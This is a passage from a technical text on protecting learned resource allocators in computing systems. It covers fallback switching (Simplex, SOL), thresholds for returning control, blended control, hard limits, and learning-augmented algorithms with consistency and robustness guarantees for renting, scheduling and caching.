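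Interference can also hide harm. If the learned policy overloads a database that both groups use, delay might rise from 100 to 300 milliseconds in both, leaving no difference between them. A monitor on total delay would detect this.

Giving each group its own servers stops the groups from competing for servers, but they still compete for anything else they share. Assigning whole sites to one policy or the other removes more of this competition, but with only one of ten sites in the holdout, a local fault at that site could look like an effect of the policy. Another option is to switch all users between the two policies in randomly chosen hours. Each hour then begins with the queue the previous policy left, so the analyst has to discard the first minutes of data. A failing learned policy also affects every user during its hours.

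## Switching control to a fallback and back

After a monitor raises an alarm, the harm continues until the fallback takes over. The switching rule has to transfer control while the fallback can still handle the situation, and it should return control only when the learned allocator is working properly again. Engineers worked on both problems for physical machines, including an F-16 fighter, before applying the same ideas to learned allocators.

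### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is the best-known design for switching control to a fallback. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) presents it as a way to upgrade a running system safely even though new components inevitably contain bugs. An unverified controller normally runs the system and can be as complex as its designers like. A simpler, trusted controller performs less well but keeps the system safe. A decision module checks what the unverified controller is about to do and switches to the trusted one if the result could be unsafe. An early prototype balanced a rod on a moving cart. Developers could upload untested controllers while the prototype was running without worrying that the rod would fall, according to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008).

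Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that building several different versions of a program makes a system more robust. Lecture slides based on Sha's, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the reasoning as a formula for the probability that a program runs for time t without failing:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. A program that fails once in ten years on average has a 90% chance of running for a year without failing. If three teams share the same budget to write three versions, and the system follows the majority, the chance falls to 83% because each version gets a third of the effort. Splitting the budget equally between the program and a backup a tenth as complex instead gives a 99.6% chance that at least one works all year. These figures assume that failures are independent and that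 the switch always works.

The backup can be simple because it has to meet only the safety requirements. In the slides' power-steering example, a mechanical linkage keeps the driver in control when the power fails, although the wheel is harder to turn. But the trusted parts must keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system crash that stops the backup or the decision module removes the protection.

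### The recoverable set

A fallback can't rescue a system from every state. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The recoverable set is a subset of these states. If the fallback takes over anywhere in this set, the system stays in it. If a car is three metres from a wall and needs four metres to stop, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable.

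The switch therefore has to happen before the system leaves the recoverable set. Let h measure how far the system is inside the set, with h = 0 at the edge, and let λ be the most that h can fall in one control step. Mehmood and colleagues switch to the fallback when

h < λ

This works for a fallback that takes effect at the next step, but many allocators respond more slowly. Suppose a queue has room for 600 more requests and is growing by 50 a second, so it will be full in 12 seconds. The fallback adds servers, which take 60 seconds to start. By then the queue would have grown by 3,000, so the switch has to happen while there is still room for at least 3,000 requests. Detection takes time too:

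room needed = growth rate × (time to detect + time to take effect)

If the monitor needs ten seconds to confirm a problem, the queue needs room for 3,500 requests. An operator with room for only 600 can shed load instead, by refusing requests until the new servers start. For that room to last 60 seconds, the queue can grow by no more than 10 requests a second, so the service has to refuse 40 a second. If detection has already taken ten seconds, only 100 places are left and the service has to refuse more than 48 a second. The growth rate in the formula should be the highest plausible one, because retries can make a queue grow faster as it fills. The new servers must also process requests faster than they arrive, or the queue won't shrink.

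The recoverable set depends on the fallback. The nearly full queue is recoverable by shedding load but not by starting servers. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues) defines "doomed states" as those from which no choice of actions is certain to avoid a bad outcome. Even a better fallback can't guarantee recovery from these states, so control has to switch before the system reaches one.

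Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set. If their estimate is too small, the system switches unnecessarily, and if it is too large, the system switches too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this uncertainty as the main constraint on designing a safe switching rule. Engineers can also enlarge the set. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backup controllers that are safe over the largest possible region and recover within a guaranteed time.

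Normal operation may also have to change so that the fallback remains usable. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision model fails. Landing immediately could put it in a tree or on a road, so the paper's controller keeps a safe landing area within reach throughout the flight, and the landing plan doesn't use the vision model. Similarly, a learned autoscaler might need to keep some servers ready to start and have a fallback that doesn't use the autoscaler's forecast.

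### Safeguards in SOL

*SOL* (2022) applies these ideas to agents, the small management programs that run on every server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure had 77 agents at the time, none of which learned on the server itself, and the researchers judged that 35% could benefit from doing so. Agents run at lower priority than customers' work, so a model on a busy server may get no processor time just when conditions are changing. An allocator that waits for its model would then keep using an outdated allocation.

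SOL therefore runs each agent as two separate loops. The model loop works as follows:

1. It collects data and discards readings that fail a validation check, such as impossible values.
2. It updates the model and makes a prediction with an expiry time.
3. It regularly assesses the model's accuracy. While the model fails this test, SOL withholds its predictions and sends default ones from a cautious rule. The model continues to train, so it can recover.

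The action loop uses the latest prediction unless it has expired. If no prediction arrives within a set time, the loop takes a safe action. It also runs an end-to-end check for signs of harm, regardless of the model's state. If the check fails, the agent takes a mitigating action and stops making its usual decisions until the problem has passed. Every agent also has a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server's normal settings. Engineers can call this function at any time, even if the agent has crashed, without knowing how the agent works.

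The researchers built three agents. SmartOverclock decides each second whether to run processors above their normal speed, which uses more power and helps only some workloads. It learns by reinforcement learning and tries a random speed 10% of the time. SmartHarvest lends customers' idle processor cores to other work and predicts how many cores the customers will need in the next 25 milliseconds. SmartMemory keeps frequently used data in fast memory and moves the rest to cheaper, slower memory. Checking how often data is used slows the server, so the agent learns how often to check each block.

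| Safeguard | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails assessment if | Overclocking earns too little compared with normal speed | Customers run out of idle cores too often | It misses more than 25% of memory accesses |
| Default prediction | Normal speed | Lend fewer cores | Move only the least-used 5% of blocks |
| If predictions are late | Normal speed after 5 seconds | Return all cores after 100 milliseconds | Leave data where it is |
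| End-to-end check | Processors have done little useful work for 100 seconds | Customers' work waits too long for a core | More than 20% of accesses go to slow memory |
| Mitigation | Normal speed | Return all cores | Move the 100 busiest blocks back |

SmartHarvest also discards censored readings, which come from periods when customers used every available core. Unlike the clinic that dropped its full days, it probably doesn't end up with a worse forecast, because the action loop gets a default prediction when there are too few valid readings. The agent then lends fewer cores, which leaves customers with spare ones, so later readings can measure their full demand.

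### How the safeguards performed

The researchers tested the agents by introducing faults on a single server. In one test, a broken SmartOverclock model always chose the highest speed. On a workload limited by its disk, which gains little from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the model assessment and by 18% with it. The same fault did little harm to a storage service that benefits from overclocking, although the agent would have kept overclocking if that workload had changed.

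| Agent | Fault or difficulty | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Predictions stop for 30 seconds | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| SmartHarvest | Model learns from censored readings | Delay up to 40% higher | Delay well under 10% higher |
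| SmartMemory | Workload repeatedly stops and starts | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

The delay in the SmartHarvest row is the 99th percentile. In other SmartHarvest tests, the safeguards reduced the effect of a broken model by up to a factor of four and the effect of a one-second scheduling delay by up to a factor of three.

The SmartMemory test shows why an agent needs to check both its model and the outcome. With only the outcome check, the agent corrected brief violations immediately, but when the model stayed inaccurate, it took several minutes to bring slow accesses back under the limit. When the agent also checked the model, it stopped using the bad predictions and avoided the prolonged violation.

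The safeguards took little extra code, with SmartHarvest needing 1,990 lines in SOL compared with 1,900 in its original form. But the researchers both designed the safeguards and chose the faults used to test them, so the results don't show how SOL would handle a fault they hadn't anticipated. The test also used a single server, so it can't show what happens when thousands of servers fall back together.

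Microsoft has since put other learned systems into production, though the two described here do not test SOL. *Automatic post-deployment management of cloud applications* describes SelfTune, a reinforcement-learning service on Azure that adjusts software settings. *Towards Building Autonomous Data Services on Azure* (2024) reports using forecasts to pause and resume databases, after finding that 77% of usage in one database service was predictable.

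*Deoxys* (2024) provides more direct evidence about fallbacks in production. It describes a system that chooses how to deal with unhealthy servers in a large cloud. The system estimates how much difference the choice of action would make, with a confidence interval. If the estimated difference is close to zero and the interval is wide, the older policy decides, but a wide interval alone isn't enough. Although only about 2.3% of requests go to the older policy, this fallback reduced the interruption rate by 18.1% in a live comparison, with similar downtime.

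### A fallback for a policy that is still learning

Mao and colleagues used a fallback to protect a system while its policy learned by trial and error. They simulated a load balancer for ten servers of different speeds. For each request, the policy chooses a server and a time limit, after which it sends a copy of the request to another server. Copies help users avoid slow servers when load is light, but they can overwhelm the system when load is heavy.

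The learned policy stays in control until any queue reaches 100 requests. The fallback then sends each new request to the shortest queue, without making copies, until every queue is empty. It will eventually empty them as long as the total load is below the servers' total capacity. The learned policy receives a penalty for time spent in fallback. Without the penalty, it would learn to overfill a queue quickly, because early in training the fallback earns better rewards than the policy's nearly random choices.

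The researchers then changed the workload three times without warning, first increasing the share of small requests, then doubling the request rate, then shuffling the servers' speeds. Each change pushed a queue past 100 and triggered the fallback. The policy adapted while the longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. On two of the workloads, its response times ended up 9.8% and 11.5% better than those of the best fixed rule. In a separate run with no fallback, queues grew without limit within the first 1% of the experiment.

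Queues grew well beyond 100 after the fallback took over, perhaps partly because copies that the learned policy had already scheduled were still arriving. The trigger therefore has to be below the level at which harm begins. Mao and colleagues write that a policy protected this way never performs worse than its fallback. That claim seems too strong, because the fallback alone would probably have avoided some of those queues. The experiment also had a clear danger signal and a fallback with a known guarantee. They acknowledge that some systems, such as self-driving cars, lack these.

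### What to fall back to

Fallbacks differ in what information they need and how much of the learned decision they replace.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | Nothing from the model or monitoring | Faulty or missing measurements | Wastes resources, or fails if demand exceeds the setting |
| Last safe allocation | A record of that allocation | Short interruptions | Becomes outdated as conditions change |
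| Simple rule | Accurate, recent measurements | Changing demand | Reacts late and can inherit a monitoring fault |
| Partial override | A way to tell which part is unreliable | Limited errors | Leaves other mistakes in place |
| Human decision | Time, information and trained staff | Slow, unusual or high-stakes decisions | Too slow or costly for frequent decisions |

The best fallback depends on what has failed. Khilji and colleagues' plain threshold rule beat the learned autoscaler only when its measurements were fresh. If measurements are late, a fixed setting with plenty of headroom may be safer. An operator can also use several fallbacks in turn. For example, an autoscaler might hold its last allocation for 30 seconds, then switch to a threshold rule if measurements are available or to a fixed number of servers if they aren't. In the example of the nearly full queue, though, even 30 seconds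 would be too long.

A fallback can override part of a learned decision and keep the parts that are still useful. *TIDAL* (2026) places virtual disks on groups of storage machines. It uses a language model to infer each disk's purpose, and from that when the disk will be busy, so that disks with different busy periods can share a group. If confidence in that inference is low, TIDAL ignores the timing and balances the groups using each disk's capacity and predicted load. This protects placement from wrong guesses about timing but not from wrong load predictions.

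*HELIOS* (2026) overrides individual actions. A language model writes policies that place services across several cloud providers, and a separate layer checks every proposed move. If a move breaks a rule, the layer drops it or replaces it with the nearest permitted move. If the policy crashes, the layer treats the crash as if no move had been proposed, and the control loop continues. But a permitted move can still be bad, so the operator also needs to monitor results.

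Human review suits tasks such as planning new servers, where a decision can take minutes. The workload can rise sharply during a distribution shift. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, a monitor sends 5% of them to staff, and each review takes ten minutes. That is 83 hours of work a day, enough for about ten full-time reviewers. If a shift raises the share to 50%, the agency needs about a hundred reviewers, who, like the model, may have little experience of the new conditions.

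### What the fallback inherits

A fallback takes over while some of the learned controller's actions are still in progress. Suppose the learned autoscaler has ordered 20 servers that are still starting. If the fallback counts only running servers, it will order 20 more. HELIOS avoids this kind of error by reserving capacity at the destination for services that are still starting or moving.

Some rules also need a history. For example, a controller that waits 300 seconds before removing servers has to know how demand changed over the last 300 seconds. Running the fallback continuously alongside the learned allocator keeps that history up to date. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues ran their processor rule this way.

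The fallback should inherit measured information where possible. TIDAL, for example, calculates the current load on each group of storage machines from recent monitoring data. If an allocator instead added up the predicted loads of all the disks it had placed in a group, prediction errors would accumulate and the fallback would start with incorrect load estimates.

### When to return control

If control switches in both directions at the same threshold, small fluctuations around it can cause repeated switching. Each switch may cause disruption. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each would keep it stable alone.

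The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for returning than for leaving. Mehmood and colleagues leave learned control when h < λ but return only when

h > mλ

where m is greater than 1. Suppose h is the room left in a queue that can grow by at most 500 requests per step, and m is 4. Control passes to the fallback when there is room for fewer than 500 requests and returns when there is room for more than 2,000. Even if the queue then grows at the maximum rate, the learned controller can run for four steps before the next switch. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha, in *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, similarly use a pair of adjustable thresholds to switch between a certified controller and an uncertified one, and prove that the combined system is stable.

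Requiring a minimum time in fallback adds protection. Jäger and colleagues designed a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The learned controller may act only if the predicted next position is safe and the fallback has been in control for at least a set time. In simulation, the combined controller stayed safe and performed about as well as established methods. Learned control should not have a matching minimum, because that would keep a failing allocator in control.

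The right minimum time on the fallback depends on how much harm a failed return does. Suppose each failed return causes a minute of slow responses before the fallback takes over again. If the system waits ten minutes before each attempt, responses are slow 9% of the time. Waiting an hour reduces this to 1.6%, but the service may then stay on the less efficient fallback for most of an hour after the learned allocator works well again. Increasing the wait after each failed return is a reasonable compromise.

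Good results under the fallback don't show that the learned allocator is ready to return. Delay may be low because the fallback runs more servers. An operator can check whether the learned allocator is ready by running it in shadow mode, giving it live inputs and recording its decisions without applying them. SOL similarly continues to train and assess a model while withholding its predictions.

Shadow mode works well for demand forecasts, because an operator can compare them with actual demand whichever policy set the capacity. It is less informative about a policy's actions. The records may show that the learned autoscaler would have run 100 servers, but not how long users would have waited. SmartOverclock avoids this problem by still trying random speeds while its model's choices are blocked, so it continues to learn whether overclocking helps. For a larger service, an operator could first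 return a small share of users to learned control and compare their results with everyone else's. This limits the damage from a mistaken return, but a test on 1% of users may not reveal a problem that appears only when the policy controls the whole load.

Mao and colleagues' load balancer returned control to the learned policy as soon as the queues were empty, even if the policy hadn't yet adapted to the new workload. That made sense for an experiment in learning, because the policy needed more experience to adapt. A policy that doesn't learn during deployment wouldn't improve with another attempt under the same conditions.

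### Gradual blending

Control can also move gradually. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposed a weighted combination of the two controllers' outputs to avoid sudden transitions. In a more recent version, AutoSafe, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, calculate the action as

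action = (1 − w) · learned action + w · safe action

The weight w rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. If d is the remaining safety margin, scaled from 1 to 0, then

w = (e^(p(1 − d)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

A larger p delays the intervention, and the system learns p along with the policy. Suppose the learned autoscaler would run 100 servers, the fallback would run 130, and half the safety margin remains. With p = 1, the fallback's weight w is 0.38 and the service runs 111 servers, while with p = 5, w is 0.08 and it runs 102. At the boundary, the fallback takes over completely for any p.

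Blending particularly helps a policy that is still learning. When a hard switch replaces the policy's action, the policy can learn little from the result about how to avoid the next switch. Mao and colleagues' penalty addresses the same problem. With blending, the learned action usually still affects the result, so the policy can learn from it. Blending also reduces random exploration near the boundary, where a bad trial would be most dangerous.

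Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with hard Simplex switching on four simulated tasks, using five training runs for each. A higher score is better.

| Task | Hard switching: score | Hard switching: violations | AutoSafe: score | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a drone to a target | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
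| Guiding a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe's clearest gain was on the drone task. Hard switching scored slightly better on the glucose task, and the difference on the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs. AutoSafe also learned on a physical cart and pole, where the policy relied less on the safe action over time.

The takeover at the boundary matters as much as the blending. An earlier blending method, which chose its weight for performance and didn't enforce safety, averaged about 47,000 violations on the drone task, compared with about 2,400 for an ordinary learned policy with no protection. AutoSafe's protection depends on having a good model of the system to calculate the safe action and the safety margin, and a large computing service may not have one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from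 Design-Time Identification* favours Simplex switching partly because blended control is hard to certify formally.

Blending also requires that a mixture of the two allocations be usable. If one allocator chooses 100 servers and the other 130, a blend of 115 is workable. But if a job needs eight processors at one site, and the learned allocator chooses site A while the fallback chooses site B, the job can't run with four processors at each. A hard switch is safer for choices like this, though an operator can still make the transition gradual by moving a few jobs at a time.

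## Limits and guarantees built into the allocator

Switching to a fallback helps only if a monitor detects the problem in time. An operator can also build the allocator so that a bad prediction does limited damage even when it goes undetected. The simplest way is to put fixed limits on the allocator's decisions. Some algorithms go further and have a proven bound on how much a wrong prediction can worsen their performance, and researchers have begun to prove properties of trained models directly.

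### Hard limits

A minimum allocation limits the shortage when a forecast is too low. Suppose an autoscaler runs 120 servers, each able to handle 1,000 requests a second, and its forecaster fails and starts predicting almost no traffic. With a minimum of 90 servers, the service can still handle 90,000 requests a second, though that is too few if real demand is 110,000. A maximum stops the autoscaler from taking servers that other services need when the forecast is absurdly high, but it also blocks the right response to a genuine surge. Operators usually choose both limits from past demand, so a large shift can make the limits wrong as well as the forecast.

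Limiting how fast an allocation can shrink gives engineers time to step in. Meta's rule allows reductions of at most 5% per half hour, so the failed forecaster could cut the service from 120 servers to about 98 in two hours and to about 60 in seven. If nobody steps in, the decline continues. Applying the same limit to increases would do harm, because a service would need more than seven hours to double its capacity in a surge.

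A minimum reserve, say 20 servers that the allocator can't assign, covers a shortage of up to 20 servers whatever caused it. If the forecast has failed, something else has to release them, such as a rule that responds to measured delay. If several services share the reserve and a shift affects them all on the same day, the reserve may run out.

A limit can also be too loose to prevent poor performance. The congestion controller Orca adjusts Cubic's window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit, by multiplying it by anything from a quarter to four. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which delays were low and Cubic kept raising the window above 100 packets, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50. The limit allowed every cut, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time.

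Several sensible limits may be impossible to satisfy together, for example if three services each have a minimum of 40 servers in a pool of 100. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, designed a program that handles such conflicts explicitly. It sits between a learned policy and a network link, checks each proposed allocation against all the limits at once, and carries out the closest allocation that satisfies them. To keep a queue below its cap, the program requires

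amount removed ≥ current queue + most that can arrive − cap

Suppose a queue capped at 700 packets holds 600, and up to 300 more can arrive in the next step. The link must send at least 200 packets from this queue to guarantee that it stays within its cap. If the link can send 500 packets per step, and the learned policy proposes 50 for this queue and 450 for a queue of bulk transfers, the program changes the allocation to 200 and 300. It has to adjust both numbers together, because raising the 50 to 200 without cutting the 450 would exceed the link's capacity.

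If the bulk queue also needs at least 350, the two requirements total 550 and the link can't meet both. The program may discard packets if the operator's rules permit it. Otherwise it reports to the operator that the limits are infeasible, applies an allocation that keeps the shortfall small, and records the size of the shortfall.

In simulation, the program made little difference to policies that already behaved well. When Bilal and colleagues used a policy designed to starve some queues, the program cut the longest delays sharply and restored the amount of data delivered. Each check took about 37 microseconds of a one-millisecond control step for 128 queues, and 335 microseconds for 512. The simulation left out the irregular timing of real network hardware and operating systems.

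The guarantee depends on the assumed maximum number of arrivals. Sometimes a contract sets this maximum and the network enforces it. Where no contract exists, Bilal and colleagues suggest using a high percentile of recent arrivals plus a margin, which is itself a forecast from past data. In their tests, as the assumed maximum became too low, arrivals exceeded it in more steps and delays grew. Old measurements make the check stricter. If the queue reading is two steps old, up to 600 more packets may have arrived since, so the program has to allow for a longer queue and the limits are infeasible more often.

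### Consistency and robustness

A hard limit restricts the allocation, but an operator also wants to know what a wrong prediction can cost. Theorists answer this by extending the competitive ratio. Let I be everything that will happen, such as the full sequence of requests, and let OPT(I) be the lowest possible cost with full knowledge of I. An algorithm has competitive ratio c if

E[cost(I)] ≤ c · OPT(I) for every I

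where the expectation covers any random choices the algorithm makes. (For some problems, including caching, the definition allows an additional constant.) A learning-augmented algorithm also receives a prediction ŷ, and it has two such ratios. It is c-consistent if

E[cost(I, ŷ)] ≤ c · OPT(I) for every I, when ŷ is exact

and r-robust if

E[cost(I, ŷ)] ≤ r · OPT(I) for every I and every ŷ

Robustness holds regardless of where the prediction came from or how it resembles the training data, so no distribution shift in the predictor can invalidate it, whereas distributionally robust training protects only against changes within a set the designer chose. Zhao and colleagues add a third property, smoothness, which describes how the ratio grows with the size of the prediction error. A smooth algorithm isn't necessarily robust, because its ratio may grow without limit.

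### Renting or reserving a server

Suppose a company needs a server for an unknown number of days. It can rent one for 1 a day or reserve one permanently for 100. If it knew the number of days in advance, it would reserve on the first day when that number was at least 100 and rent otherwise, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 100 and the number of days.

Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and reserve on day 100. This costs at most 199 when the optimum is 100, a ratio of just under 2. Trusting a prediction completely gives the optimal cost when the prediction is right. But if the company expects to need the server for 50 days, keeps renting, and ends up needing it for 1,000, it pays 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio keeps growing without limit the longer the server is needed.

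Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a paper from 2018, give a rule between these extremes. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and b is the price of a reservation:

- If the predicted need is at least b days, reserve at the start of day λb.
- If the predicted need is shorter, reserve at the start of day b/λ.

Both days round up to a whole number. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the company reserves the server on day 50 if the prediction is long and on day 200 if it is short, provided it still needs the server then.

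| Predicted need | Actual need | Cost | Best possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Short | 200 days | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The general bounds follow from the same cases. After a long prediction, the company pays at most λb in rent and b for the reservation. If the prediction was right, the optimum is b, so the ratio is at most

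(λb + b) / b = 1 + λ

If it was wrong, the worst moment for the need to end is just after the company has reserved, on day λb. The optimum is then λb, and the ratio is at most

(λb + b) / λb = 1 + 1/λ

If a short prediction is correct, the company only rents, which is optimal. If it is wrong, the worst case is a need that lasts until day b/λ. The company has then paid at most b/λ in rent plus b to buy, while the optimum is b, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ. The rule is therefore (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust, which gives ratios of 1.5 and 3 when λ is 0.5.

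| λ | Reserve after a long prediction | Reserve after a short prediction | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Day 10 | Day 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | Day 25 | Day 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | Day 100 | Day 100 | 2 | 2 |

At λ = 1 the rule ignores the prediction. Every smaller value improves the result when predictions are right and worsens the guarantee when they are wrong. According to Zhao and colleagues, no deterministic rule can improve one of these ratios without worsening the other when b is large. The operator has to choose λ before knowing how good the predictions are, and adjusting it as errors appear would need a separate proof.

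Small prediction errors do little harm. If the company expects to need the server for 101 days but needs it for 99, it pays 149 instead of the optimal 99, a ratio of 1.51. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT), where η is the error in days and OPT is the optimal cost. Here that bound is 1.54.

Choosing the reservation day at random improves consistency from 1.5 to about 1.22 for a robustness of about 3. The randomized guarantees apply to the average cost, so an unlucky draw can cost more.

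Kumar and colleagues tested both versions in simulation, with needs of 1 to 400 days and random prediction errors that averaged zero. With λ = 0.5, the fixed rule beat the best randomized algorithm without predictions even when the errors had a standard deviation of 200 days. These results are somewhat optimistic as a guide to performance under distribution shift, because a shift tends to push many predictions in the same direction. If a forecaster underestimates every project at once, the average ratio may be close to the worst case, though it still can't exceed 3.

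The rule also works for a fleet whose size varies daily. The operator treats the first server needed each day as one rental problem, the second as another, and so on. If demand is three servers on Monday and five on Tuesday, the fourth server is needed only on Tuesday. Each problem has the same bounds, so the total does too. The proof assumes that a reservation lasts forever, but cloud reservations usually expire. Zhao and colleagues point to separate results for a version with expiry, called the Bahncard problem.

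### Sharing a processor between jobs

Kumar and colleagues also studied how to divide one processor among waiting jobs to minimise the sum of their completion times. Running the shortest job first is optimal, but the scheduler has only predicted lengths. Giving every unfinished job an equal share of the processor needs no predictions and has a competitive ratio of 2.

One method gives a share s of the processor to the job with the shortest predicted length and divides the rest equally among all unfinished jobs, including that one. With s = 0.5, a 1-hour job running alongside a 10-hour job gets three-quarters of the processor and finishes after 1 hour 20 minutes if the predictions put them in the right order. If the order is wrong, the short job gets a quarter and finishes after 4 hours. The long job finishes after 11 hours either way.

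| Method | Sum of completion times, right order | Sum, wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted job first | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| Equal shares | 13 hours | 13 hours |
| Split processor, s = 0.5 | 12.3 hours | 15 hours |

The method needs no monitor because part of the processor always runs equal sharing, which doesn't use the predictions. Equal sharing takes at most twice as long on half a processor as on a whole one, and work done by the other half can only make jobs finish earlier, so its ratio rises from 2 to at most 4. If a share s of the processor follows the predictions, the method's ratio is at most 2/(1 − s) however wrong they are, and at most (1 + s)/(2s) when they are exact, which is 1.5 for s = 0.5.

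In a simulation with 50 jobs, most of them short and a few extremely long, shortest-predicted-first did very well when prediction errors were small but deteriorated quickly as the errors grew. The split method did no worse than equal sharing even with very large errors, so it performed much better than its guarantee of 4. The theorem assumes that all jobs are ready at the start and that pausing a job adds no overhead.

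Sharing works here because the scheduler can take the processor back at any moment. A hospital can't split a bed between patients or reassign it an hour later. Assigning beds resembles online matching, where an allocator has to assign each arrival immediately and permanently. Without predictions, the standard randomized guarantee for matching is 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the best possible number of matches. Zhao and colleagues cite several methods that add predictions, but each has its own assumptions about how arrivals occur and what the model predicts.

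### Guard for caching

When a program requests a page (an item of data) that isn't in the cache, the cache has to load it and usually evict another. The best choice is to evict the page whose next request is furthest away, but this requires knowing future requests. A learned cache predicts when each page will next be requested. A simple algorithm called BlindOracle always follows these predictions, so it is optimal when they are right and can be arbitrarily bad when they are wrong.

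Older safeguards against bad predictions protect every page from eviction for a while after each request. This prevents some correct evictions, so the cache is no longer optimal when predictions are perfect. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guard, which protects a page only after a mistake is visible in the requests, so it needs no estimate of the model's accuracy.

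Guard divides time into phases. When a phase starts, it marks every page in the cache as old and unprotected. A page loses the old mark when a program requests it or the cache evicts it. When no old pages are left and the cache needs space, a new phase starts. If a requested page is missing and the cache is full, Guard does one of two things:

- If the cache evicted that page earlier in the same phase, Guard evicts a random old page and protects the returning page until the phase ends.
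- Otherwise, the learned algorithm chooses which unprotected page to evict.

For example, a cache with room for three pages might hold A, B and C when a program starts alternating between D and A, never using B or C again. When the program requests D, a bad prediction leads the cache to evict A. When it requests A, BlindOracle may evict D, and if this pattern continues, every request is a miss while B and C sit unused. With Guard, the return of A shows that the cache should have evicted B or C instead. Guard evicts one of those two and protects A, so A and D are both in the cache and all further requests are hits. The optimal policy has one miss and Guard has two.

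With perfect predictions, a page never returns in this way while an old page remains, so Guard never intervenes and the cache stays optimal. That makes it 1-consistent. The robustness bound for a cache of k pages is

2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) + 2

For 100 pages this is about 12.4. The server rule can't both be 1-consistent and have a useful robustness bound, probably because the money has been spent by the time a mistaken reservation is discovered. A mistaken eviction, by contrast, causes only one miss before Guard can respond.

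Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested Guard on recorded memory requests from 13 standard programs. The numbers below are misses relative to the optimal policy, averaged over the programs.

| Predictor | Learned algorithm alone | With Guard |
|---|---|---|
| PLECO, based on access probability | 1.404 | 1.226 |
| POPU, based on past frequency | 1.261 | 1.203 |
| LRB, a trained model | 1.281 | 1.171 |

The common rule of evicting the least recently used page scored 1.478. Guard also did better than the other protection methods the researchers tested with these predictors. Each page in this test competed for 16 places, for which the theorem guarantees a ratio of only 8.6, so the bound is a poor guide to typical performance. A bound can even allow a cache to miss every request, as a bound of 12.4 does for a 100-page cache when the optimal policy misses 10% of requests.

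The theorem covers algorithms that, given perfect predictions, evict the pages an optimal policy would evict before evicting any others. It assumes that every miss carries the same penalty and that the cache size is fixed, so it doesn't cover a cache whose size changes because it shares memory with other services. Guard adds a small, constant amount of work per request, but as Zhao and colleagues (whose survey shares several authors with the Guard paper) point out, that figure excludes the time the model takes to make its predictions.

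### Certificates for learned controllers

Guard treats the learned model as a black box. *C3* instead trains a congestion controller, based on Orca, to satisfy stated properties, and uses a verifier to prove when it does. Yang and colleagues chose two properties:

- **Performance:** if delays from queuing have been high for several steps, the controller doesn't enlarge the window, and if they have been low, it doesn't shrink it.
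- **Stability under noise:** an error of up to 5% in the measured delay changes the window by at most 1%.

The verifier carries ranges of values through every layer of the network, because testing individual delays could never cover every possible value. For example, if a network calculates the change in the window as 3 − 4d, and the delay d is anywhere from 0.75 to 1, the change must lie between −1 and 0. This proves that the window won't grow for any delay in that range.

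This method can fail to prove true statements. If d lies between 0 and 1, then d − d is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as separate ranges gives −1 to 1. Splitting the range in half narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5. C3 splits its ranges into five pieces during training and 50 during testing, which makes the proofs more precise but takes longer.

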